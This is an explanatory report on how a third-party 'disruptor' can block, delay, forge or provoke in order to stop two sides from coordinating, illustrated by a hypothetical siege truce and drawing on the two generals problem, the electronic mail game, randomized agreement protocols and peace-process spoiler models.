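# How Third Parties Disrupt Communication to Stop Two Sides from Coordinating

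## The problem: two sides want a deal and a third wants it to fail

Two parties who would both gain from an agreement can still fail to reach one, because each has to rely on the other and learns about the other only through messages and visible behaviour. A third party who gains from their failure can try to cause it by interfering with the messages or staging events that make each side doubt the other. Computer scientists, game theorists, radio engineers and scholars of peace processes have all studied parts of this problem, under different names. In this report, a "disruptor" is any party that acts to stop two others from coordinating. The term includes the "spoilers" of the peace-process literature, who are usually factions or leaders that expect to lose from a peace.

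In late October 2026 the United States brokered a local ceasefire around Oleshky, a Russian-occupied city in southern Ukraine where an estimated 2,000 remaining residents had been short of food, water and medicine for months. On the second day both sides said it was holding, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Local Ukraine Ceasefire Holds for Second Day* (2026). This kind of truce is a stand-down, in which both sides stop or reduce hostile activity and each is safe doing so only if the other does too.

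In a similar hypothetical siege elsewhere, there are two commanders, North and South, and a smuggling ring that sells food to the trapped residents at siege prices. The ring will lose its trade once aid trucks can pass. It cannot beat either army, but it can stop a deal by making just one commander unsure enough of the other.

### The stand-down game

How unsure is enough? Give each commander two choices and put numbers on the results:

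| | The other stands down | The other stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| Stand down | 4 | 0 |
| Stay armed | 2 | 2 |

A commander who stays armed gets 2 whatever the other does, so neither gains by luring the other into disarming. This is a significant simplification. If staying armed while the other disarmed gave a commander more than 4, and disarming alone was still worse than staying armed, each would stay armed even if sure the other would disarm, and the ring would have no deal to prevent.

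Let p be North's probability that South will stand down. Standing down is then worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p to North on average, and staying armed is worth 2. North should stand down if 4p is at least 2, so p must be at least 1/2. The confidence threshold is how likely the other side must be to act for acting to be worth the risk, and here it is 1/2. Krafft, Baker and colleagues give the general formula in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016). If acting together is worth a, acting alone is worth b and staying safe is worth c, the threshold is (c − b)/(a − b).

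Suppose next that a commander who stands down alone gets overrun, so that the payoff for that outcome is −20 instead of 0. The payoffs for a joint stand-down (4) and for staying armed (2) stay the same. Standing down is now worth 4p − 20(1 − p), or 24p − 20, which exceeds 2 only if p is above 22/24, about 0.92.

The ring's job is much easier in the harsh version. If a commander is 95% confident that the other side will stand down, standing down is worth 2.8 on average, compared with 2 for staying armed. At 90% confidence it is worth only 1.6, so the commander stays armed. The ring therefore needs to lower the commander's confidence by only five points, whereas in the mild version it would have to lower it from 95% to below 50%.

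Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, write the same threshold as M/(M + 1), where M is the loss from acting alone divided by the gain from acting together, both measured from the safe choice. M is 1 in the mild version and 11 in the harsh one. (The formula also points to a second way of wrecking the deal: the ring could leave everyone's beliefs alone and raise M, for instance by arming a militia that would fall on whichever side disarmed first.)

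Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, one where both sides stand down and one where both stay armed, because in either case neither side has a reason to switch alone. In the harsh version, the armed outcome is "risk-dominant", which roughly means it is the better bet for someone with no idea what the other side will do. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites earlier work that found that persistent small shocks can push players towards the risk-dominant outcome in the long run. That result concerns evolution and learning over many rounds, so it fits a series of local truces better than a single one. It still suggests that a patient disruptor can succeed with small disturbances.

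### Why a confirmed message is not enough

North's threshold applies to its belief about what South will do. South is making the same calculation about North, so North also has to consider what South believes, and what South thinks North believes. Common knowledge would be ideal. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an everyday example. Every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late, while each thinks nobody else knows. If one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge because all of them heard it and saw the others hear it.

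The commanders of North and South communicate by courier. North sends word that it will stop firing at dawn. When the courier arrives, South knows of the offer, but North does not know that South knows. South sends a confirmation, which tells North that the offer arrived, but South does not know whether the confirmation did. As Halpern (2018) explains in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, each successful trip adds one level of knowledge, but no number of trips produces common knowledge as long as a courier might fail to arrive. This is true even if every courier gets through, and it is the central difficulty in what computer scientists call the two generals problem.

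Morris and Shin show that a few confirmations can fail to produce coordination, even when neither side needs certainty. Suppose that each message has a small, independent chance ε of being lost, that the two sides confirm every message, and that South will not stand down without an offer. North sends its offer and hears nothing. Either the offer was lost, with chance ε, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, with chance (1 − ε)ε. Given this silence, the probability that the offer was lost is 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than half. If couriers fail one time in a hundred, North is only 49.75% confident that South has the offer, which is below the threshold of the mild game and further below that of the harsh one. So North stays armed if it hears nothing. South can work this out, so it needs to know that its own confirmation arrived. The same calculation repeats at every later step, so neither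 side ever stands down.

The two sides can fix this by agreeing beforehand that North will send one message and South will not confirm it. North then learns nothing from hearing no reply, and its confidence that South has the offer is 1 − ε. Both can stand down as long as ε is below 1/(M + 1), which is one half in the mild game and one twelfth, about 8%, in the harsh one. The agreement changes the default on silence, meaning what a party has agreed or decided to do if an expected message does not come, without making the couriers any better.

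Morris and Shin measure how close a group is to common knowledge using common p-belief, which replaces knowing with a confidence of p or higher at every level. Each member has at least that much confidence in the fact, at least that much confidence that all the members do, and so on without end. One unconfirmed message can produce common p-belief at a high p, but an endless chain of confirmations cannot produce it even when p is one half. People may reason in roughly this way. Krafft and colleagues fitted four models to data from an earlier coordination experiment, and the model in which players estimate common p-belief fitted best.

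Philosophers still dispute how much of this carries over to actual commanders. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that it can be rational to coordinate without common knowledge, and that the models rule this out only because they assume common knowledge that both parties are rational. Without that assumption, North may think it likely enough that South would go ahead anyway, and the unravelling stops after a few messages. This seems right about commanders, but North still has to put the chance that South will stand down above the threshold of 1/2 or 0.92, and a disruptor tries to lower that estimate.

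### What a disruptor can do

A channel is any path by which one side's message reaches the other, such as a courier, cable, radio link, hotline, or software connection. Most of the ring's options act on a channel, and different options damage different beliefs.

- It can block messages, by stopping the courier or by jamming, which means filling a channel with noise or traffic so that nothing else gets through. North then doubts that South has the offer. If South was expecting to hear, South doubts that North still wants the deal.
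- It can delay them, which attacks the belief that both will move at the same time. Morris and Shin work through a case in which every message arrives, either at once or a moment later with even odds, and the two sides have no shared clock. If each moment of acting alone costs enough, each prefers to wait until the other has surely started, and neither starts.
- It can forge or alter them. The target is the belief that a message came from its supposed sender and means what it says. Once a forgery comes to light, genuine messages lose weight too, so the damage outlasts the lie.
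- It can listen and expose. The messages arrive intact and on time, but the ring leaks them to hardliners on South's side. North's doubt is now about whether South's commander can still deliver, and both may suspect the other of the leak.
- It can stay off the channel altogether and provoke. A shell fired from near South's lines an hour before dawn attacks North's belief in South's intentions, or in South's control over its own troops, with every message delivered.

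A third party can use interception (reading, holding back or altering a message on its way) for any of these except the last. Reliable delivery prevents only blocking and delay, so even a perfect hotline would not stop the leak or the shell.

### What silence means

Messages also go missing by accident, through noise, congestion or breakdown. This is ordinary loss, as opposed to the adversarial loss that a disruptor causes on purpose. The side waiting for a message receives nothing in either case, so it can't tell from the silence alone which kind of loss occurred.

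Sending repeated messages works against ordinary loss. Tamir, Livshits and Shadmi (2021), in *Simple Majority Consensus in Networks with Unreliable Communication*, describe the standard method. If each messenger is caught with probability p, independently of the rest, the first general sends enough messengers to make it as likely as desired that at least one arrives, then acts without waiting for a reply. Even if each messenger has a 50% chance of being caught, sending four gives North a 15 in 16 chance (about 94%) of reaching South, which is above the harsh threshold.

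The arithmetic assumes that each courier gets through or fails independently of the others. A ring that holds the only bridge stops four couriers as easily as one. If North sees a 10% chance that the ring holds the bridge, its confidence that South has the offer can't exceed 90%, however many couriers it sends, and 90% is too low for the harsh game. A second route would help, provided that the ring isn't waiting there as well.

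A channel's past reliability is also a poor guide to whether the next message will arrive, because a disruptor can let a month of routine traffic through and stop only the message that matters. Halpern points out that even the chance of ordinary congestion is very hard to estimate and that a malicious party's aims are often unknown, so computer scientists tend to look for methods that don't depend on knowing either.

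Each commander can misread silence in two ways. If North mistakes a blocked reply for a refusal, the ring has succeeded in stopping the deal. If North mistakes a refusal for a blocked reply, it may stand down alone and get the −20. A side that has changed its mind can also blame the smugglers for its silence. North therefore can't safely ignore silence just because it knows a disruptor exists. In the harsh game, North needs to be at least 92% sure that a silent South is standing down before it stands down itself.

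Suspecting that messages are missing may be enough to stop a group from coordinating. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four LLM agents (large language models set up to send messages and take actions) play a stag hunt in which all four had to cooperate. When the researchers told the agents that they would see only some of one another's messages, the whole group cooperated in 0 to 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without telling the agents, the group cooperated in 80 to 100%. Some of that difference comes from the wording of the prompts, which also left out the number of players in the second condition. Even with no messages hidden, the group cooperated in 70% of rounds with the fuller prompt and 100% with the shorter one. Still, with the fuller prompt, cooperation fell from 70% to 5% or less when messages were hidden and the agents were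 told so, even though no disruptor was present.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

No single method covers the whole problem. A proof can establish, for every protocol, what the two sides can or cannot guarantee when an opponent decides which messages arrive, but it doesn't show how common such opponents are. Strategic models include what the disruptor stands to gain or lose, so they can address when disruption is worthwhile, though their conclusions are only as reliable as the payoffs the modeller assumed.

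Experiments test whether people behave as the models assume, but they may not represent disruptors well. In *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (2018), players whose task was to prevent a group from agreeing on a colour made little use of messages to do it. A student playing for a small payment is probably a less determined opponent than a smuggler whose livelihood is at stake.

Peace processes provide enough cases to compare, and the disruptors in them have a great deal at stake. But the record is selective, because it omits talks that collapsed before anyone heard of them. A truce that fails after an attack might also have failed anyway. Single historical cases can show, sometimes from the disruptor's own papers, which message someone stopped or forged and what the other side concluded from it. They are poor evidence of how often such plots occur, because historians mostly write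 about the ones that worked or came to light.

Radio engineers can measure how much of a signal was lost and whether the pattern looks like interference or an attack, while the commanders in the siege could only guess. These measurements only cover the signal up to the receiver, and a commander may not believe them.

With AI agents, researchers can rerun the same encounter hundreds of times while changing only one thing. They can also see more than any observer of a real truce. For example, *Be Careful Who You Trust* separates each agent's original choice from the public action that later agents saw, so researchers don't mistake a corrupted report of a choice for a change of mind.

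## What proofs show when an adversary controls delivery

Suppose the smuggling ring can stop any courier on any day, and both commanders know it. Computer scientists study this case with a message adversary, an imagined opponent who decides which messages arrive. The adversary has no payoffs, so the model leaves out whether a capture would be worth the trouble. Halpern treats the two generals as one team playing against an environment that controls communication. The question is what the team can guarantee whatever the environment does.

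### Removing the last message

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) sets three conditions for a solution. The commanders must always make the same choice. Each must choose by a fixed deadline. If both want the same thing and every courier arrives, they must do that thing. Without the third condition, they could meet the other two by agreeing to stay armed forever. When couriers go missing or the two sides want different things, either choice is acceptable as long as both make it.

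No procedure meets all three conditions. One possible procedure uses three couriers, who carry North's offer, South's confirmation, and North's acknowledgment of that confirmation. If both sides want a truce and all three couriers arrive, both stand down.

1. The ring stops the third courier. North can't tell, because North sent that courier and expected no reply. North therefore stands down as before. South has to match North, so South stands down too.
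2. The ring also stops the second courier. South sent it, and South hears nothing afterwards in either case, so South still stands down. North has to match.
3. The ring stops the first courier as well. North hears nothing back, exactly as in step 2, and stands down. South has to match, so both now stand down although no message has arrived.
4. Now suppose South wants to keep fighting. North has heard nothing and can't know this, so North stands down and South has to match. Suppose next that North wants to keep fighting too. South can't know that either, so again both stand down.
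5. Let the couriers through again, one at a time. By the same reasoning, no single courier can change the outcome. At the end both sides want to fight, every courier arrives, and both stand down, which breaks the third condition.

Using a hundred couriers only makes the chain of steps longer. At each step, one commander sees exactly the same thing as in the step before, so that commander has to act the same way and the other has to match. The argument's standard is demanding because a procedure fails if it goes wrong under even one unlikely pattern of captures.

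Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described the problem in a 1975 paper on the design of network communications. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (Godard and Perdereau, 2021) says their version concerned gangsters plotting a big job. Jim Gray named the problem the "Two Generals Paradox" in 1978 and stressed the endless need for acknowledgements. He was writing about databases, where two computers must either both record a transaction or both discard it.

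In a 1990 paper, Halpern and Moses explained why the problem has no solution, which researchers already knew. Halpern's later account gives two theorems from the paper. The first extends the point about couriers and common knowledge to every procedure, provided that the environment can delay messages without limit. The second is that in any system that guarantees a coordinated attack, the generals have common knowledge of the attack when they make it. Generals who won't attack without a message therefore never attack. The second theorem covers only procedures that guarantee coordination, so it doesn't apply to a commander who would settle for being 92% sure.

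### Which losses the commanders can survive

A real ring has too few men to watch every road. Godard and Perdereau ask which limits on the ring are enough to make agreement possible. In their model each general sends one messenger a day. They also strengthen the third condition so that if both sides want the same thing, they must do it even when messengers go missing. If the two sides used a procedure that meets this condition, the ring could not stop a truce that both want.

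| Whom the ring can capture | Can the two sides always agree? |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes, in one day |
| Messengers from one side, and both sides know which | Yes, in one day |
| Messengers from one side, but neither knows which in advance | Yes, in two days |
| At most one messenger a day, from either side | No |
| Any messenger | No |

If only North's couriers are at risk and everyone knows it, both commanders can follow South's wishes, because South's courier always gets through.

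When neither commander knows whose couriers are at risk, they need a second day. Each sends its wishes on the first day and reports on the second whether the other's message arrived. If North missed South's first message, North knows that the ring is working against South's couriers, so its own report is sure to arrive. Both then follow North's wishes. If North received South's first message but not its second-day report, North knows that its own couriers are safe and that South received its first message. Both commanders therefore always know whether both first messages arrived. If both did, each commander knows what the other wants, and they can apply any rule they agreed on beforehand.

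The ring that captures at most one messenger a day defeats every procedure, even though it looks weaker. On the first day there are three possibilities: only North's messenger arrives, both arrive, or only South's arrives. South can't tell the first from the second, since it gets North's message either way. North can't tell the second from the third. After r days there are 3^r possible histories, and Godard and Perdereau show how to arrange them in a line so that any two neighbours look the same to one of the commanders.

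Suppose North wants to stand down and South does not. At one end of the line, only North's couriers arrive. North has heard nothing and can't rule out that South wants a truce too, so the third condition requires North to stand down. At the other end, only South's couriers arrive, and by the same reasoning South has to stay armed. The outcome therefore has to change between two neighboring histories on the line. One of the commanders can't tell those two histories apart and makes the same choice in both, so in one of them the commanders must make different choices.

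The number of captures matters less than what a commander can infer from each one. Even if the ring takes every courier one side sends, the two sides can still agree, because the other side can infer from the first missing courier that its own couriers are safe. Under the one-a-day ring, a commander can infer from a missing courier only that their own courier got through that day.

Oddly, Godard and Perdereau's theorem implies that the commanders can reach agreement if they know the one-a-day ring will eventually capture at least one messenger, but not if it might never capture any. Even when agreement is possible, it has no fixed deadline.

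Delay is also less harmful if it has a known limit. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) gives an example in which two generals want to attack at sundown and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. The first starts preparing when the emissary leaves, the second starts when the emissary arrives, and both are ready by sundown.

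They manage this without common knowledge in the usual sense. Two hours after the emissary leaves, the first general is sure that the message has arrived. If it has only just arrived, the second general can't rule out that it left only an hour ago, and so can't be sure that the first general knows. Removing that doubt takes another hour, and so does each further level of knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses therefore propose a new definition, in which each level of knowledge attaches to an event, such as sending or receiving, rather than a moment in time. The definition requires what they call co-occurrence, meaning that either both events happen, perhaps at different times, or neither does.

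In Morris and Shin's case, a small uncertain delay stopped both sides from acting, but those sides had no shared moment to aim for, whereas here they can use sundown. If the ring can only delay couriers, up to a known limit, it can't stop a truce that the two sides set for a recognisable time far enough ahead. If it can hold a courier indefinitely, a message may never arrive, and Halpern and Moses's theorems apply again.

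### A random number the ring cannot see

In the 1990s, Varghese and Lynch stopped requiring guaranteed agreement and asked how small the chance of the parties deciding differently could be. Aspnes describes their procedure for any number of parties, and the version for two commanders is short.

The commanders exchange couriers for r rounds, and every message contains everything the sender knows. Each commander keeps an "information level", which starts at 0. When a message arrives, the recipient sets their own level to one more than the highest level they have heard from the other side. If every courier gets through, both levels rise by one each round and reach r.

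Before the first courier leaves, North secretly draws a key, which is a whole number from 1 to r, each equally likely, and includes it in every message. At the end of round r, a commander stands down only if it knows that both sides want a truce, knows the key, and has a level at least as high as the key.

The two levels never differ by more than one, since a commander reaches level 7, for example, only by hearing that the other has reached level 6. If the levels are equal, both commanders make the same choice. If they are 6 and 7, the commanders make different choices only when the key is exactly 7. The levels depend on which couriers arrived, not on the key, so the chance that the commanders disagree is at most 1/r.

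With ten rounds and two willing sides, the ring can produce results like these:

| What the ring does | Final levels (North, South) | Both stand down | One stands down alone | Both stay armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops nobody | 10, 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops only South's last courier | 9, 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Stops everyone from day 7 | 6, 6 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Stops everyone from day 7 except North's courier that day | 6, 7 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
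| Lets through only North's first courier | 0, 1 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Stops everyone | 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The ring can therefore still prevent the truce with certainty by stopping everyone. The procedure only protects a commander from standing down alone. If each side must stay armed whenever the other is unwilling, no procedure could do better when no one gets through, because a commander who has heard nothing can't rule out that the other side is unwilling.

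In the harsh version of the stand-down game, where standing down alone is worth −20, the worst case for South is the fifth row. South's average payoff there is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 2 = −0.2, compared with 2 if it ignores the procedure and stays armed. With a hundred rounds, the same attack leaves South with an average of 1.78, which is not much worse than staying armed. If the ring is absent and every courier arrives, South gets 4. More rounds therefore make taking part more worthwhile, provided that the two sides have time for them.

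The ring must not learn the key. If it reads North's first message and finds that the key is 7, it can let every courier through for six days and then only North's on the seventh. South reaches level 7 while North stays at 6, so South stands down alone. Reading the message raises the chance of a split from 10% to 100%. An informer in North's headquarters who revealed the key would do as much damage. Aspnes notes that the ring can perhaps be allowed to see where messages are going, as long as it can't see their contents.

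Participants who are people with interests of their own might not follow the procedure once they see the key. South sees it too, so if South is at level 7 and the key is 7, South knows that this is the one case in which North might be a level short. The 1/r limit applies before North draws the key, so South can no longer rely on it. A commander who is free to reconsider might stay armed, and North, anticipating this, might want a level to spare as well. The procedure is therefore better suited to computers, or officers who will follow standing orders, than to commanders who reconsider at the last moment.

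*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) shows that information levels measure how deeply a commander's knowledge is nested. At level 1, North knows what both sides want. At level 2, it knows that South knows this too, and at level 3, it knows that South knows that North knows. When North draws the key, it randomly chooses how deep the knowledge must go before anyone acts on it. The ring can always cut the exchange off at some depth, but it can't tell which depth the key requires.

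Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also show that no procedure can do better. Varghese and Lynch had proved that the chance of a split can't be below 1/(r + 1), slightly less than the 1/r this procedure achieves. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raise the limit to 1/r, assuming as Varghese and Lynch did that both must stay armed if either side is unwilling. A commander stands down with probability 0 if no message arrives, and must stand down with probability 1 if every message arrives. Their proof connects these two cases by a chain of r steps. At each step the two commanders' probabilities can differ by at most ε, the permitted chance of a split, since otherwise they would split too often. The probability therefore rises by at most ε per step, so ε must be at least 1/r.

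The improvement is easy to see with a single round. The older limit did not rule out a one-round procedure that splits only half the time. But if just one courier arrives, its recipient sees exactly what it would have seen if both had arrived, and must stand down. The other commander has heard nothing and must stay armed, so a split is certain.

If at least one message arrives in every round, as with the one-a-day ring, the limit falls much faster, to a constant times 1/3^r, where 3^r is the number of histories in Godard and Perdereau's line. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove only that no procedure can do better than this limit, and they leave open how close a procedure can come to it.

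### The electronic mail game

The two generals proof applies to commanders who won't accept any risk that one attacks without the other. Most commanders would accept some risk, and Rubinstein (1989) asked in *The Electronic Mail Game* whether that would allow them to coordinate.

Adapted to the siege, the game has two possible situations. In one, a truce helps neither side. In the other, which has probability p below one half, each side gains M compared with staying armed if both stand down, while a side that stands down alone loses L, which is larger than M. Only North learns which situation holds. If a truce is worthwhile, North's computer automatically sends South a message, South's computer automatically confirms it, North's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message has the same small chance ε of being lost. The commanders then see how many messages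 their own computers have received and choose whether to stand down.

North stays armed if a truce is no use. South's machine receives nothing if a truce is no use, which has probability 1 − p, or if a truce is worthwhile but the first message is lost, which has probability pε. If p is 0.4 and ε is 0.1, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.04, so when South receives nothing, it is about 94% sure that a truce is no use and stays armed.

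When North knows that a truce is worthwhile but has had no reply, the chance that its own message was lost, rather than the reply, is 1/(2 − ε), or about 53% when ε is 0.1. This is the same probability as in the commanders' case. South stays armed if it received nothing, so North would more likely than not be standing down alone. Since North has more to lose than to gain, it stays armed. If South has received one message and heard nothing after confirming it, the chance that its confirmation was lost is also 1/(2 − ε), so it stays armed too. The same argument applies after any larger number of messages.

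Neither side stands down, however many messages get through. If ε is 1%, there is a 90% chance that the first ten messages all arrive. Both commanders then know that a truce is worthwhile, each knows that the other knows, and so on for several levels, yet they act as if they had never communicated. Rubinstein's point was that "almost common knowledge" can lead to very different behaviour from common knowledge. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, finds that the result also holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

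The result depends heavily on replies being automatic. In 2001 Binmore and Samuelson let the players choose whether to send and read messages, and deducted a little from their payoffs for doing either. According to De Jaegher's *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (2007), they found that the two sides can then act on a single message, or on a message and one confirmation. But the two sides may also get stuck requiring long chains of confirmations, because if each expects the other to wait for a tenth confirmation before acting, each does best to wait for it too.

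De Jaegher argues that the long chains survive only because each confirmation in these models proves that the previous message arrived. In practice, people can say "OK" to a message they never received. Suppose the two sides expect an offer, a confirmation and a second confirmation. South never receives the offer and sends nothing, but then receives a message from North thanking it for its confirmation. To keep the chain going, South would have to punish this by staying armed. Yet North had no reason to go to the trouble of sending a message if it planned to stay armed itself. South should therefore take the message as an attempt to rescue the truce, and stand down. Once North can count on that, it doesn't need to wait for South's confirmation, and the long chain cannot be sustained.

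Only arrangements with one message, or one message and one confirmation, pass this test. De Jaegher also finds that chains with confirmations of confirmations are not evolutionarily stable, so a population of players is unlikely to keep using them.

The two sides may still disagree about which short arrangement to use, because whoever sends the last message bears the risk that it fails. Suppose a truce is worthwhile and couriers fail 5% of the time in the harsh game, where M is 2 and L is 22. With a single message from North, North gains 0.8 on average over staying armed and South gains 1.9. If the arrangement also requires a confirmation from South, North gains about 1.8 and South only 0.76.

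A lookout can help too. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2018), in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, imagine a general who sees from a distance that somebody has entered the other camp. That person might not be the messenger, but the sighting makes it more likely that the message arrived. In their model, each player gets a second, slightly unreliable signal of how many messages the other has received. If these signals are accurate enough, there are equilibria in which both act. In the best of them, one player relies mainly on messages and the other mainly on the lookout. With harsh payoffs and 5% of couriers failing, the lookout can be wrong at most about 4% of the time for such equilibria to exist. There is also still an equilibrium in which both always stay armed, so better information makes a truce possible but doesn't guarantee it.

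### When the ring chooses the losses

Rubinstein's calculation assumes that each message has the same, independent chance of failing. A ring that chooses which courier to stop breaks both assumptions.

Let a be the chance that the ring stops North's offer, and b the chance that it lets the offer through but stops the reply. If North hears nothing, the probability that the offer went missing is a/(a + b). With random loss, a is ε and b is (1 − ε)ε, so a is slightly larger and the fraction is just above one half. With a ring, the fraction can be anything from 0 to 1. If North has reason to think that the ring stops replies three times as often as offers, then North can be 75% sure after hearing nothing that South has the offer. If South will act on an offer, 75% is enough for North to act in the mild game, though not in the harsh one, so the unravelling need not begin in the mild game.

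North can't safely rely on that figure, however, or on any fixed estimate of where the ring will strike, because the ring can change its habits in response. If North starts standing down despite silence, the ring does best to stop the offer, which leaves North standing down alone. If silence makes North stay armed, stopping the reply is enough to prevent a truce. The electronic mail game therefore shows neither that a ring can always prevent a truce nor that the commanders can reach one despite the ring. The outcome depends on what the ring wants and what it loses by making each capture.

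The remedies for random loss weaken for similar reasons. One unconfirmed message works in the harsh game if its chance of failing is below one twelfth, but now the ring sets that chance. De Jaegher's argument assumes that messages can be lost but not forged. If the ring can forge an "OK", South can no longer infer that whoever paid for the message wants a truce. The ring could also fool the lookout by sending a decoy into South's camp.

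Varghese and Lynch's 1/r limit is more robust because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how often couriers fail. The randomness comes from North's draw, so the limit covers every pattern of captures the ring might choose without knowing the key. The commanders need to keep the key secret, and both sides must follow the rule. They still have no protection against a total cut in communication.

### Changing the link

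*What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (Borrill, 2026) argues that the two generals result comes from a poor choice of model, one-way messages, rather than a limit on coordination itself. Borrill would replace messages with two-way transactions that either complete for both ends or fail for both. A completed transaction would itself be common knowledge, so neither end would need to confirm anything. The paper's example is Open Atomic Ethernet, a network design in which each transmission also acknowledges earlier ones.

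Borrill accepts that the theorems are correct for the systems they describe, and that an adversary could still prevent a transaction from completing. A ring that cuts the link therefore stops the truce, as before. At most, the design could ensure that neither commander ever stands down alone, which would improve on the 1/r risk in Varghese and Lynch's procedure.

The design probably cannot offer even this against someone who chooses when to cut the link. Each end can learn whether the transaction completed only from signals that cross the link. Even if each transmission acknowledges the ones before it, the last one has no acknowledgement, and the ring can cut the link at that moment. The proof that removes the last courier applies equally to the last transmission. In Gonczarowski and Moses's terms, the design assumes co-occurrence, but a ring that can cut the link can let one event happen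 without the other.

Borrill points out that some operations inside computers, such as swapping the contents of two memory locations, already happen completely or not at all. But the hardware can treat both halves of a swap as one operation, with no enemy between them, while the ring is in the valley between North and South. Borrill also draws an analogy with a theory in physics in which light does not leave its source until something absorbs it, but this doesn't explain how two distant machines would agree on whether a cut came just before or just after the transaction completed.

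## Strategic models of a third party who creates distrust

A third party can create distrust even when every message arrives on time and unaltered. Suppose North has received an offer from South when a shell fired from somewhere behind South's lines hits North's fuel depot. North may now trust the offer less. Game theorists have modelled this kind of disruption by giving the third party its own aims and letting the two sides revise their beliefs after each event.

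### An attack as evidence of bad faith

In *Sabotaging the Peace*, Kydd and Walter (2002) asked why extremists wreck some peace processes and not others. Their model has three parties: a government, the moderates it negotiates with, and extremists on the moderates' side who oppose any settlement. The moderates know whether they intend to honour a deal, but the government doesn't. The government may also be unsure whether the moderates could stop the extremists if they tried.

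Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), explain the sequence without the mathematics. The two sides reach an agreement that requires each to lower its guard. Extremists then try to attack, and the moderates decide whether to try to suppress them. The government then decides whether to go ahead with the deal. It can see whether an attack happened, but it can't easily see how hard the moderates worked to prevent it. A single successful attack may therefore end the agreement even if the moderates sincerely tried to stop it.

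After an attack, the government has to decide whether the moderates couldn't stop it or didn't want to. If it believes the moderates are strong, it will find it hard to accept that they couldn't, so the attack counts heavily against them. If it believes they are weak, it expected attacks anyway and learns little. Kydd and Walter conclude that violence is most likely to wreck a deal when the government thinks the moderates are strong. They cite Israeli reactions to Hamas attacks after Yasser Arafat's 1996 election victory, which had made him look powerful.

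The siege can illustrate the arithmetic with invented figures. North is 95% sure that South's commander is sincere and will stand down. It thinks an insincere commander would stay armed and let the smuggling ring do as it liked.

| | Commander thought strong | Commander thought weak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack if the commander is sincere | 10% | 70% |
| Chance of an attack if the commander is insincere | 80% | 80% |
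| North's confidence before the night | 95% | 95% |
| North's confidence after an attack | 70% | 94% |
| North's confidence after a quiet night | 99% | 97% |

For the strong commander, the probability of sincerity and an attack is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and the probability of insincerity and an attack is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. After an attack, the probability that the commander is sincere is therefore 0.095/0.135, or about 70%. In the harsh game North needs 92%, so it stays armed. With the weak commander, the same attack lowers North's confidence by less than one percentage point, and the truce survives.

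North may not know how strong the commander is. If it thinks strong and weak are equally likely, an attack lowers its confidence in South's sincerity to 90%, just low enough for the attack to succeed, and raises its estimate of the chance that the commander is weak from 50% to 84%. With these figures, the attack succeeds if North initially puts the chance that the commander is strong at 40% or more.

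South's commander therefore needs to look strong to be worth negotiating with, but weak once a shell has landed. A sincere commander who can't control smugglers may also be unable to control the troops. If there is a 10% chance that the troops would ignore an order to stand down, North's confidence can't exceed about 86%, and the harsh deal fails even without an attack. The finding is only about how much an attack damages an otherwise acceptable deal, so it doesn't mean that deals with weak leaders are more likely to last.

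Because the government can't see whether the moderates are really cracking down, Kydd and Walter suggest remedies such as outside monitors who could report on it. Suppose monitors in the siege report a crackdown 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. A favourable report after the shell would raise North's confidence in the strong commander from 70% to about 96%, enough to save the truce. Outside enforcement helps by raising the penalty for breaking the agreement. It would also help to make standing down alone less dangerous. In the mild game, where the threshold is one half, the attack would have failed even without monitors.

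The argument depends on sincere moderates being visibly better at preventing attacks than insincere ones. An insincere commander who planned to betray North later might suppress the ring for now, to keep North's trust. Attacks would then be about as common under either kind of commander, so North could learn little about the commander's sincerity from an attack or a quiet night. North also learns little from an attack that nobody could have stopped, so South has good reason to help North find out exactly where the shell came from.

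*On the Dynamics of Extremist Violence* (Kıbrıs and Kıbrıs, 2015) drops another assumption, that extremists always want the deal to fail. In its model, an armed faction outside the negotiations receives a series of peace offers and can accept one or keep fighting in the hope of a better one. The faction's best policy is to set a minimum and accept the first offer above it. That minimum depends on factors such as how much it loses by fighting and how uncertain it is about later offers. On this view, the commanders might buy off the smuggling ring, perhaps by hiring it to drive the aid trucks. They would still have trouble finding the right price, because the ring gains by exaggerating how much it needs.

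### How a known troublemaker can start a panic

In Kydd and Walter's account, the attack is evidence of how well the moderates police their own side. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), study a disruptor who only speaks in public. Everyone knows what this person wants, and the speech is "cheap talk": the speaker gives up nothing by making it, and it commits nobody to anything. It can still push two sides into a conflict that neither wanted.

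Replace the smugglers for now with a hardline faction in South's army. It wants South to fight on and would like North to disarm. Each commander chooses between a hawkish action, such as staying armed, and a dovish one, with these payoffs:

| | The other is dovish | The other is hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| Dovish | 0 | −d |
| Hawkish | μ − c | −c |

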